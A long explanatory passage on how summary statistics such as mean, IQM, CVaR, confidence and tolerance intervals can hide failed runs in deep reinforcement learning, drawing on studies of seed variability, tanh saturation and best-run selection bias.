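In practice, the bigger problem is that designers often set the penalty far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Of the nine for which they could calculate the relevant values, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

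Knox and colleagues then calculated the break-even crash rate for each reward function. For example, if a successful trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 99, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in 100 ends in a crash. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, driving would still score better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine came from a racing game, but neither explains a gap that large.

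The way researchers choose rewards probably explains part of it. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the simplest designs still use a hand-picked collision penalty, and that no existing safety standard defines safety in a way that designers could use to set that penalty.

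Keeping the penalty low also has a practical benefit, because an agent that crashes often early in training may learn that the best way to avoid a large penalty is not to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Even the right penalty does not help if no failure occurs during testing. The company in the driving example penalized accidents correctly, but its dangerous car still had an 82% chance of a perfect score over 10 million miles. A penalty ten times larger would not change that score.

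## How each summary statistic treats the worst runs

The numbers a study reports may not show its failed runs. Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms 20 times each on a Control Suite task, where scores range from 0 to 1,000. The erratic algorithm scores 900 in 18 runs, but in the other two it never learns and scores 0. The steady algorithm scores 850 in all 20 runs.

| Summary of the 20 runs | Erratic | Steady | Which looks better |
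|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 810 | 850 | Steady |
| Median (middle score) | 900 | 850 | Erratic |
| IQM (mean of the middle half) | 900 | 850 | Erratic |
| Mean of the worst 10% of runs (CVaR) | 0 | 850 | Steady |
| Standard deviation | 277 | 0 | Steady |
| Standard error of the mean | 62 | 0 | – |

The steady algorithm has the higher mean because the mean includes the erratic algorithm's two zeros. The erratic algorithm has the higher median and IQM, even though it fails one time in ten. Statisticians call these two measures robust because a few extreme values have little effect on them. Here the extreme values are the failures, so both measures hide them more than the mean does. The erratic algorithm's IQM would stay at 900 even if five of its 20 runs failed, and its median would stay at 900 even if nine did.

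The mean doesn't reliably reveal failed runs either. With one failed run instead of two, the erratic algorithm would average 855 and rank first. A mean of 810 also doesn't show whether two runs failed or all 20 scored 810.

A developer who can discard failed runs can still reasonably rank the erratic algorithm first, since getting a policy that scores 900 takes only about 1.1 runs on average. The median and IQM describe how well the algorithm does when it works, but they are not evidence that it is reliable.

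### Uncertainty and spread

Many papers plot the mean with a band of one standard error on each side. For the erratic algorithm, the band runs from 748 to 872, and none of the 20 runs falls inside it.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It estimates how far the measured mean is likely to be from the true mean, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 2,000 runs and the same 10% failure rate, the standard-error band would extend only about 6 points on each side of the mean, even though 200 runs had failed. The standard deviation would settle at about 270, because it measures how much the runs differ from one another. Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to report uncertainty as if it were variation between runs.

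One standard deviation either side of the erratic algorithm's mean gives a band from 533 to 1,087, which leaves out both failures and extends past the highest possible score. Such a band suits bell-shaped data, but most of the results Tanaka and Mahmood tested were not bell-shaped.

A 95% confidence interval is wider than the standard-error band but still describes the mean. The usual formula for 20 runs multiplies the standard error by 2.09, which gives 680 to 940 for the erratic algorithm. The steady algorithm's 850 lies inside that interval, so 20 runs are not enough to show that its true mean is higher.

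These intervals can also be badly wrong if the sample happens to contain no failures. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task on which about 5% of runs scored very poorly. In one sample, all ten runs did well. Four of the intervals calculated from this sample were too optimistic and missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. An interval that makes fewer assumptions did contain the mean, but it was so wide that telling DQN apart from another algorithm would have taken as many as 1,000 runs.

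Researchers sometimes choose the number of seeds by checking when the confidence interval stops shrinking quickly. Tomilin and colleagues did this for CRAX and settled on ten seeds, because their intervals narrowed only slowly after five. This is a sensible way to decide how precisely to measure a mean, but a failure that affects one run in ten would still have a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the ten runs.

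### Why researchers adopted the interquartile mean

The IQM became popular because scores from different games are hard to combine. One game can dominate a mean over many Atari games, as the Atlantis scores showed. Researchers often avoided this by averaging the runs on each game and reporting the median of those averages. But an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing that median.

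Agarwal and colleagues showed that the median was also very uncertain. They trained six algorithms or variants 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a total of 15,600 runs, and tested every final policy on 100 episodes. They repeatedly drew small random samples of these runs to see what a study of ordinary size would have reported.

The medians varied so much that a small study could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. For example, OTR looked better than DER in published figures but worse in the larger sample. Agarwal and Castro (2021) report in *RLiable* that the published medians typically overestimated CURL, SPR and DrQ and underestimated DER.

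Agarwal and colleagues also copied the results of one algorithm, SPR, and raised the copy's scores by a known percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. When they compared SPR with itself using 100 runs, the medians could still differ by 20%.

The IQM was a compromise that uses far more of the data than the median, but a few huge scores cannot dominate it. Researchers could use it to detect the same improvements with far fewer runs than the median required. Small samples also distorted it less. Going from three runs to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.05 and its expected IQM by only 0.006.

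The researchers recommended reporting the IQM with a "stratified bootstrap" confidence interval. To calculate one, a computer randomly draws a new set of runs for each game from the original runs, and can draw the same run more than once. It calculates the IQM of all the drawn runs, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the IQMs. This worked well on Atari 100k with ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

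This solved Agarwal and colleagues' problem of how to compare algorithms across many games without hundreds of runs, but it does not reveal failures. If the researcher in the 20-run example bootstraps the erratic algorithm's IQM, only about 1% of the resampled sets contain the six or more zeros needed to pull the IQM below 900, so the 95% interval runs from 900 to 900. The steady algorithm's interval runs from 850 to 850. A reader would conclude, with no apparent uncertainty, that the erratic algorithm is better.

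The IQM removes as many scores from the bottom as from the top, although the usual argument for it is about unusually high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that a few runs with such scores often skew Atari results.

### Which scores the IQM discards

On a suite of games, the IQM pools the scores from every run of every game, then drops the lowest and highest quarters. With five runs on each of 26 games, it drops about 32 of the 130 scores from each end. Whether it drops a failed run therefore depends on the scores in all the other games.

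Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the IQM removes whole games instead of unusual runs. In their Atari 100k figures, averaged over four algorithms, the human-normalised score is below 0.1 on six games: Seaquest, Private Eye, Alien, Amidar, Chopper Command and Asterix. If every run scored its game's average, all the runs of these six games would be in the bottom quarter, and an algorithm could score zero in every one without changing its IQM. At the top end, the IQM would drop every run of Boxing, where the average is 6.35.

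A failed run lowers the IQM a little if it happens on a game where the algorithm usually does well, because it takes a place in the bottom quarter of scores and pushes a better score into the middle half. The drop is the same whether the failed run lands just below the cut-off or scores far worse than random play.

In *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents explore unfamiliar environments, one variant of the method collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by the IQM of coverage, a measure of how much of each environment the agent explored, but fifth by the median.

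One of the collapses lowered the variant's median across environments, because the runs in each environment are averaged before the median is taken. This happened in a maze called PointMaze-H, where the failed runs pulled the variant's mean coverage down to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the main method. In the other maze, AntMaze-H, the variant's mean coverage was 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the main method. This collapse did not change the median, because AntMaze-H would have been the variant's worst environment anyway. The paper's table of means and standard deviations for each environment shows both collapses.

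The IQM hides failures most directly when researchers apply it to the runs of a single task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained with nine seeds and dropped the two best and two worst runs before averaging. The paper used the IQM because the returns had long tails or split into two groups in several settings. If one of those groups consists of failed runs, the average excludes up to two of them.

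Patterson and colleagues warn against this use. On small test tasks, they saw "low-probability catastrophic failure events" from DQN in nearly every environment. Some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and others flew a lunar lander into space. They argue that dropping these runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They consider the IQM most useful across collections of games, where some games are almost trivial and others almost impossible.

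### Profiles, optimality gaps and averages of the worst runs

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting performance profiles alongside the IQM. A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. The steady algorithm's profile stays at 100% until the threshold reaches 850 and then drops to zero. The erratic algorithm's profile falls to 90% at a threshold of zero, stays there until 900, and then drops to zero. A reader can see that one in ten of the erratic algorithm's runs failed and that the rest beat the steady algorithm.

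The profile also shows why the other summaries disagree. For scores that are never negative, the mean is the area under the whole curve, which here is 90% of 900, or 810. The IQM uses only the part of the curve between the heights of 25% and 75%, so the missing 10% at the top does not affect it.

Failures are harder to see when a profile combines many games. One failed run out of 130 lowers the curve by less than one percentage point, and the failed run looks the same as an ordinary run on a game the algorithm has never learned. Lim and colleagues add that Atari profiles usually have a wide horizontal axis to fit the highest scores, which squeezes the low scores into a narrow strip. A separate profile for each game avoids these problems, but Tanaka and Mahmood would have needed more than 100 plots for their two main algorithms.

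Researchers still use this combination of statistics. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reports the IQM and a performance profile over 26 Atari games with five seeds each, and puts results for each game in an appendix.

Another recommendation was the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, write it as

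gap = (1/n) × Σ max(γ − xᵢ, 0),

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores and γ is the target. On Atari, the target is usually 1, the human reference score. Scores above the target add nothing, so a spectacular result on Atlantis cannot make up for a failure on Zaxxon. Every failed run counts, in proportion to how far it falls short.

The target has to suit the task. With a target of 1,000, the gap is 1,000 minus the mean, because no score can exceed 1,000. That gives 190 for the erratic algorithm and 150 for the steady one. If the researcher decides that 800 is good enough, only the failures count, and the gaps are 80 and 0. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets when there is no obvious choice.

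Their third addition, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other, averaged over tasks. It is less helpful for finding failures because a loss by 850 points counts the same as a loss by one point. The erratic algorithm wins 90% of the comparisons.

The most direct way to measure the worst runs is to average them, as CVaR does for a chosen fraction of the worst results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting CVaR alongside the average for safety-critical tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the mean of the worst 20% of runs, the single worst run and the share of runs that reach a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the mean of the bottom 25% of pooled runs, but as a way to track progress on the hardest games.

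CVaR depends heavily on the fraction chosen. The erratic algorithm's CVaR is 0 for the worst 10% of runs, 450 for the worst 20% and 540 for the worst 25%.

CVaR also depends on very few runs, since the worst 10% of 20 runs is only two. If the erratic algorithm's true failure rate is 10%, another study with 20 seeds would have a 12% chance of finding no failures and reporting a CVaR of 900, a 27% chance of finding one and reporting 450, and a 61% chance of finding two or more and reporting the correct value, 0. A researcher with five seeds can do little more than report the worst run.

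All these calculations use one score per training run, already averaged over episodes. To find failing episodes, researchers have to examine each policy's worst episodes separately. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) does this for safety costs by testing each trained policy on 100 episodes, averaging the costs of the worst ten, and plotting every policy as its own point. The plot shows differences between seeds that the means and standard deviations hide. In a longer test of one HalfCheetah policy, 85 of 200 episodes had costs more than ten times the safety limit, while other episodes formed a separate low-cost group.

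### How wide a range has to be

A range of percentiles is another way to describe spread, and it does not assume a bell-shaped curve. A fifth percentile of 300, for example, means that about 5% of runs scored below 300. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score).

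Tanaka and Mahmood call this the min-max IPR-90. The erratic algorithm has a spread of 90% and the steady one has a spread of 0%. MuJoCo tasks have no fixed maximum score, so they use the highest and lowest returns from their own experiments. Other researchers would need to use the same limits to get comparable numbers.

They suggest 5% as a reasonable level of variation because that was the highest value in their supervised learning experiments. However, the measure can miss failures that affect fewer than about one run in 20. If only one of the erratic algorithm's 20 runs had failed, a common method of interpolating between scores would put the 5th percentile at 855 and the spread at 4.5%, which meets the suggested standard. With two failures, the spread would be 90%. The spread is also close to zero if every run fails, so readers also need to see the median, which Tanaka and Mahmood report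 alongside the spread.

These percentiles describe the runs in the sample. To describe future runs, Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals. A tolerance interval might be, for example, a range that contains, with 95% confidence, the scores of at least 90% of all runs the algorithm could produce. It is wider than the percentile range when there are few runs. As runs are added, it approaches the percentile range, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks toward zero width.

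A tolerance interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the data cannot extend past the best and worst runs observed. This sets a minimum number of runs. The range from the worst to the best of n runs covers less than 90% of the distribution with probability

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹,

which is also the chance that at most one of n runs comes from the worst 10% of the distribution. The result has to be 0.05 or less to give 95% confidence. It is 0.052 for 45 runs and 0.048 for 46, so the researcher needs at least 46 runs.

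The range from the lowest to the highest score gives only 61% confidence of covering at least 90% of future runs when there are 20 runs, and 8% when there are five. An interval for the central 70% needs only 14 runs, but with a large sample it would leave out about 15% of runs at each end, including all of the erratic algorithm's failures. A researcher who cares only about low scores can drop the upper limit and, with 29 runs, be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will score no lower than the worst of the 29.

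Tolerance intervals can show a difference in the worst runs as well as in typical ones. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used them to study how often an agent should learn from stored experience. With one replay update per step, the interval was much wider than with eight, and its lower end was worse.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals rigorous but harder to interpret than a plain percentile range. They argue that even with five runs, a percentile range reflects the observed spread better than a standard deviation does. That is a fair argument for using a percentile range to describe those five runs, but the range doesn't help predict how a sixth might perform. For that purpose, a tolerance interval has an advantage because calculating it shows that five runs are too few.

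### Average learning curves that no run followed

Learning curves can also mislead, because researchers usually average the runs at each point in training. Suppose every run scores 0 for a while and then jumps to 900, but at a different time in each run. The average curve would rise smoothly, and a reader would wrongly think the algorithm improves gradually.

Averaging can also make different kinds of failure look identical. If two of 20 runs score 0 throughout training and the other 18 score 900, the average curve is a flat line at 810. The curve is the same if every run scores 900 except for a tenth of its training, when it collapses to 0, and exactly two runs are at 0 at any moment. The median, standard deviation and percentiles also match at every moment. Only the curves of individual runs show whether two runs never learned or all 20 temporarily lost what they had learned, and the two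 problems have different remedies.

Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the run with the median overall score. When they did this for DQN on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the median run fluctuated much more than the average curve. Their tolerance bands still combine the runs separately at each time step, so readers could not use the bands alone to distinguish the two cases above.

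Tanaka and Mahmood's run-wise percentile highlighting keeps every run intact. It ranks the runs by their average return over all of training, draws all their curves faintly, and highlights the curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In the first case above, the 5th-percentile curve would lie flat at 0, and in the second, each highlighted curve would show a temporary collapse.

Ranking runs by their average score over training can still make some failures easy to miss. A run that scores 900 for the first 90% of training and then drops to zero for good averages 810, so it ranks above a slow learner that averages 700 but ends with a working policy. The collapsed run's curve is still on the plot, but a reader has to look for it among the faint lines. Ranking by final score would put that run at the bottom.

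## Experiments that repeat training many times

To find out how often training fails, researchers have to run the same algorithm many times and count the failures. Early evidence came from small batches of runs. Henderson and colleagues took ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seed, split them into two groups of five, and found that the two average curves differed significantly. This showed that an average over five seeds can be misleading, but not how often it is. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and someone who tries many of them will probably find one where the averages are far apart. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, says researchers can get such gaps "with careful selection".

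Irpan also programmed the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm and tested it on Gym's Pendulum task, which gives more reward the closer the pole is to vertical. After he fixed the bugs, three of ten runs still failed. PPO's failure rate on pendulum-swingup is also 30%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the algorithm and the reward are different. Irpan noticed that the 25th percentile stayed close to zero in another paper's plot of ten TRPO runs on a version of HalfCheetah with rarer rewards, so about a quarter of those runs were failing too.

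These failures slow research down. Irpan expected to get the algorithm working in two or three weeks, but it took him six. He writes that if supervised learning code did no better than chance in 30% of runs, he would be almost certain it had a bug. When reinforcement learning code fails this way, the cause could be a bug, a badly chosen setting or bad luck, and ruling out bad luck takes more runs.

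### 11,800 runs on 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 tasks, 11 from Gymnasium's MuJoCo suite and 48 from the Control Suite. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run one million. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes.

The distribution of the 100 scores on a task usually had one of three shapes: a rough bell curve, a single peak with a long tail on one side, or two separate peaks. Pendulum-swingup had two peaks, with the 30 failed PPO runs in the lower one, outside the standard-deviation band. A statistical test found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68% of cases. With 100 runs, the test can detect departures too small to matter, so not all of these cases are as extreme as Pendulum-swingup.

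The table shows averages over Control Suite tasks, as percentages of the maximum return. The first three rows cover all 48 tasks and the last two cover 21.

| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 5th-percentile run | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Median run | 28.9% | 26.4% |
| 95th-percentile run | 35.1% | 32.6% |
| Distance from 5th to 95th percentile, all of training | 29.3% | 19.9% |
| Distance from 5th to 95th percentile, last 100,000 steps | 33.4% | 25.3% |

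SAC varied less than PPO, but both varied far more than the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood consider reasonable. On the walker-stand task, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900. The last row shows more variation than the one above it, so the slower runs were not catching up by the end of training.

The last two rows leave out 27 tasks on which at least one of the algorithms in the study almost always did badly. Even PPO's 95th-percentile run averaged less than 200 out of 1,000 on 26 of the 48 tasks, and SAC's did on 24. An average hides failures only when other runs succeed, so it doesn't hide these, where nearly every run scored low. These results come from default settings, and tuning an algorithm for each task might prevent some of the failures.

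Few researchers have the computing power for this many runs. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that their percentile measures are harder to use for large language models, because even one training run takes so much computation.

### Why some runs never learn

Bjorck and colleagues looked for the cause of failed runs by ruling out one explanation at a time. They trained their camera-based agent 40 times on each of five Control Suite tasks. Earlier results had varied most on these tasks, so failures are probably less common in the rest of the suite.

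Pairs of runs that shared the same initial weights and first random experience ended with almost uncorrelated scores, so something else must cause the failures. It must happen early in training, because the failed runs on the walking task fell behind the others near the start.

To test whether the tasks were so delicate that an agent had to stumble on the right behaviour at once, the researchers took good walking policies and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. The scores fell gradually, so the task tolerates many poor actions. Testing each policy on only ten episodes added some noise, but little compared with the differences between runs.

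Some runs might also have failed because the agent could not interpret the images early in training. To test this, the researchers started new runs with the image-processing layers from a run that had learned the task well. On the walking task, the standard deviation was 429 over ten runs, compared with 350 for the original agent, so starting with trained layers did not prevent failures.

They found the problem in the tanh function at the end of the policy network. For each motor, the network produces a number z, and the action is tanh(z) plus some random noise for exploration. The algorithm improves the policy by calculating how the predicted return Q would change if the network's weights θ changed:

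∂Q/∂θ = Σ (∂Q/∂aᵢ) × (1 − tanh²(zᵢ)) × (∂zᵢ/∂θ),

where aᵢ is the action for motor i. The middle factor equals 1 when z is 0, but only about 0.01 when z is 3 and 0.0002 when z is 5. In the failed runs, the average action stayed close to the maximum force throughout training, so the gradient stayed close to zero. The noise still made the agent try different actions, but it could barely learn from them.

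Irpan describes a similar failure, in which a simulated two-joint arm was supposed to reach for a target but learned to spin at full force instead. He blames the initial weights, which already produced extreme actions. That may be true of his run, but the starting point did not decide the outcome in Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs.

The strongest evidence for their explanation comes from the remedies they tried, each with ten seeds. The first five in the table limit z or the network layers that produce it. The next three are general ways to make training more stable.

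| Change to the agent | Walking: mean | Walking: standard deviation | Five tasks: mean | Five tasks: average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 769 | 350 | 405 | 181 |
| Normalise last hidden layer of the policy | 957 | 8 | 478 | 84 |
| Normalise last hidden layer of both networks | 962 | 7 | 568 | 92 |
| Layer normalisation | 952 | 14 | 507 | 142 |
| Penalise large values of z | 956 | 15 | 468 | 100 |
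| Limit z directly | 952 | 17 | 438 | 85 |
| Raise the learning rate gradually | 670 | 423 | 384 | 169 |
| Cap the size of each gradient | 676 | 425 | 351 | 188 |
| Start with smaller weights in the last layer | 386 | 444 | 279 | 199 |

"Both networks" means the policy network and the network that predicts returns. Normalising the last hidden layer rescales its outputs to a fixed overall size, so they can no longer make z extreme.

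Standard deviations this small mean that none of the 50 walking runs with the first five remedies failed. If each run had still had a one-in-five chance of failing, the chance of 50 clean runs would be about one in 70,000. Smaller initial weights did not help, which fits the finding that the starting point is not what matters.

A low standard deviation can mean that an agent fails consistently. Limiting z directly cut the standard deviation on the acrobot task from 76 to 17, but the mean also fell from 122 to 13 because the agent failed almost every time.

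Bjorck and colleagues then combined three changes: normalising both networks, penalising large z, and training more on the images early in each run. Across 21 tasks, mostly with ten seeds each, the combination cut the average standard deviation by more than half. Two further changes, aimed at tasks where rewards are rare, cut it to less than a third of the original. Normalisation was therefore only one part of the improvement. The combination of three changes did worse than the original agent on two tasks.

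Large values of z do not explain every failure. After the first combination of changes, four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation, including pendulum-swingup, had rare rewards, and well-behaved gradients do not help an agent that has never received a reward.

### Does normalisation help other algorithms?

Tanaka and Mahmood retested the remedy on PPO and SAC by adding layer normalisation, normalisation of the last hidden layer, or both, while keeping all other settings the same. They compared the median score and the variation between runs.

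Normalisation usually made PPO's results more consistent without lowering the median much, or raised the median. It helped PPO most when both methods were used together. With SAC, the variation generally stayed the same or increased. On finger-spin, for example, where a robot finger has to keep an object turning, the gap between good and bad runs narrowed for PPO but not for SAC.

One possible reason is that SAC's bonus for varied actions already discourages the nearly constant, extreme actions seen in the failed walking runs. Bjorck and colleagues cite earlier work in which saturated outputs hampered SAC's exploration once this bonus was removed. If that is the reason, normalisation solves a problem that SAC rarely has, and SAC's variation comes from something else. Scores alone cannot confirm this. SAC might also benefit from normalisation with different settings.

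Anyone who wants to prevent failed runs therefore has to find out why their particular algorithm fails. Bjorck and colleagues had warned that the best remedy probably depends on the algorithm.

### When more runs changed the result

Several papers from 2026 show how a handful of runs can mislead. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best. One was a variant of DQN for MountainCar, where a run either solves the task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. The variant averaged −178.6 over three seeds, because two runs failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, because eight runs reached the goal.

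The small sample overstated the failure rate here, although small samples usually miss failures. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten three-seed studies will contain at least two failures. No single run scored close to either average.

The original DQN failed in all ten runs, and the new version succeeded in eight. This improvement almost disappears when Li and colleagues convert the scores to a scale where 1 is the best. The original gets 0.908 and the new version 0.937, because the conversion places the worst possible score near the top of the scale. They therefore advise readers to use the success rate for this task.

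On a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and move it, the experiment used only three seeds. The original version of SAC averaged 6.8 points, and the rewritten version averaged 964.7, a 141-fold improvement. Its three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Only one run learned anything, so it is impossible to tell whether the new version usually fails or was unlucky twice.

Small samples can also make a result look more certain than it is. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight CRAX tasks and checked how the 95% confidence intervals changed as they added seeds. On average, the intervals were about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks, one with a robot arm and one where the agent pushes a block, the intervals were wider with 20 seeds than with three.

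That is surprising, because going from three seeds to 20 would normally cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. The first three runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped there would have had no warning that later runs would turn out very differently. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because the agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

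In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action, on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A planner tested possible actions in the world model and carried out the most promising one. In five of eight training runs with identical code, the planner's landings improved at first and then became much worse. None of eight runs on Reacher, the simulated arm, showed this collapse.

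Smolyanskiy and Shock first studied a single training run and reported that a measure of the model's internal structure could predict such collapses. The correlation between the measure and the planner's score was −0.71 in that run but ranged from −0.55 to +0.79 in other runs, and they withdrew the claim.

The table gives the failure counts from these experiments. The last column gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each true failure rate.

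| Algorithm and task | Runs | Failed | Compatible failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized Advantage Function, Pendulum (Irpan) | 10 | 3 | 7–65% |
| PPO, pendulum-swingup (Tanaka and Mahmood) | 100 | 30 | 21–40% |
| Rewritten DQN, MountainCar (Li and colleagues) | 10 | 2 | 3–56% |
| World model, LunarLander (Smolyanskiy and Shock) | 8 | 5 | 24–91% |
| World model, Reacher (Smolyanskiy and Shock) | 8 | 0 | 0–37% |

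Only the experiment with 100 runs gives a reasonably precise failure rate. These rates don't measure how often deep reinforcement learning fails in general, because researchers tend to single out tasks where failures are frequent enough to notice.

### Can researchers just discard the failed runs?

A developer may not care that 30% of runs fail, because only one has to succeed. If each PPO run on the pendulum task has a 70% chance of success, four runs will produce at least one working policy more than 99% of the time. On average, it takes 1.4 runs to get one, which requires little computation in a lightweight simulator.

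This argument doesn't justify leaving failures out of published results. Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that report only the best few of several runs. A reader who trains the algorithm once will often get a worse policy than expected. Comparisons between algorithms are also unfair unless each had the same number of runs, since even a poor algorithm will look good if researchers run it often enough.

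Picking the winner also inflates its score, because the best result is usually partly luck. Smolyanskiy and Shock compared two policies, one trained inside their world model and one trained in the game itself. For each, they saved 20 checkpoints and picked the one with the highest average over 100 episodes. They then tested both picks on 100 new episodes:

| | Average on the episodes used for picking | Average on new episodes |
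|---|---|---|
| Trained in the world model | 217.5 | 189.5 |
| Trained in the game | 193.0 | 183.7 |

In the new test, the first policy's lead shrank from 24 points to 6, and a 6-point lead could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the first policy was better, but Smolyanskiy and Shock now describe the two as equally good. Developers who keep only their best run need to test it the same way, on episodes they didn't use to choose it.

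Li and colleagues faced the same problem when they picked the best of many rewritten algorithms. They retrained and retested the winning versions of PPO and DQN, and seven of the nine scored slightly lower than before.

### How early failures become visible

Discarding failures takes less computing time if developers can spot them early. Suppose 30% of runs fail and a developer can recognise a failure halfway through. Getting one working policy then takes the computing time of about 1.2 full runs on average, instead of 1.4.

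On the walking task, most runs that had made no progress by the halfway point never did. Stopping them there would have saved time, but a strict rule would also have stopped the few that learned later. The warning sign that Bjorck and colleagues found, actions stuck at full force, is informative only when it persists, because nearly all runs begin that way.

Li and colleagues used early stopping on a large scale. They tested each rewritten algorithm for 50,000 steps with one seed, gave the more promising ones 200,000 steps with two seeds, and trained only the finalists for a million steps with three. Each search took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training every candidate fully. They acknowledge that early stopping can eliminate algorithms that start slowly but would eventually have done well. Testing with a single seed can also eliminate a good algorithm because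 of one bad run.

Some failures show up only when someone tests the policy in its environment. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's experiments, the world model's predictions on recorded flights kept improving while the planner's landings got worse. They tested 108 possible warning signs based on recorded data, and none was reliable. The most promising one had a correlation of 0.82 with the collapses in the first group of runs, but almost no correlation in 12 new runs.

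Their explanation is that the recordings contain only situations that human pilots got into, while the planner's own actions can lead it into others. Most crashes and landings also happen at the end of a flight, and the model predicted them poorly. For a crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a reward of about −10, when the true value was −100. A developer can solve the problem in a simulator by flying a few test landings at each checkpoint, but each test with a real spacecraft could end in a crash.

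Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same result. One seed led to a collapse on one model of graphics card but not on another, so a developer who gets a good policy has to save the policy itself, not just the seed.

### Learning on a real robot

Discarding failed runs works much less well when training happens outside a simulator. A robot that takes 20 actions per second would need to run non-stop for almost six days to complete the 10 million steps of one PPO run in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments. If that run failed, the six days would be lost and the motors would still be worn. Tanaka and Mahmood had training outside a simulator in mind when they chose to score runs on all of training instead of only the final policy.

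A successful run can do damage before it succeeds. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four safety methods exceeded the cost limit during training as well as at the end. In one task, where a humanoid robot must move forward without breaking a speed limit, all four methods finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. For a method called P3O, the average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. These violations harmed no one in simulation, but with a real robot they could have hurt someone standing nearby, and the run would still appear safe in a table of final scores.

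Failed runs are also hard to discard if every copy of a product learns separately after it is sold, so the failure rate matters more than the score of the best run. If 1,000 household robots each had to learn a task in their owners' homes and 30% of runs failed, about 300 customers would have a robot that couldn't do the task. The company could send those customers a copy of a policy that had worked elsewhere, but only if it noticed the failures and the policy also worked in their homes.

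### Good runs can still produce unsafe policies

Repeating training shows how often an algorithm produces a policy with a good average score, but not how often that policy will fail. Bjorck and colleagues tested each policy on ten episodes, which was enough to tell which runs had learned to walk. But a policy that falls in one episode out of 20 has a 60% chance of completing ten episodes without a fall. More training runs would not help measure that policy's failure rate, because each run produces a different policy.

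The two LunarLander policies, each the best of its kind, had almost the same average return on the 100 new episodes. Smolyanskiy and Shock counted any return below −100 as catastrophic. The policy trained in the game had one such episode, with a return of −153. The policy trained in the world model had five, the worst with a return of −420. It also had more near-perfect landings, 70 compared with 49. The difference in failures could be due to chance, and it would take many more episodes to find out which policy is safer.

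## Experiments that replay or further update a trained policy

Replaying a trained policy many times shows how often it does badly. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) did this with Atari agents. They trained agents with three algorithms (PPO and two relatives, A2C and ACKTR) on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using ten seeds for each pairing of algorithm and game. Each of the 150 trained policies then played its game 100 times.

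### How much one policy's scores vary

On Q\*bert, A2C averaged 2,425 points with a standard error of 54, but hardly any game ended near that score. The scores formed two peaks, one on each side of the mean. The same policy produced both the high and the low scores, so discarding bad training runs would not have removed the low ones. ACKTR and PPO did not show two peaks on Q\*bert, so the game itself is probably not the cause.

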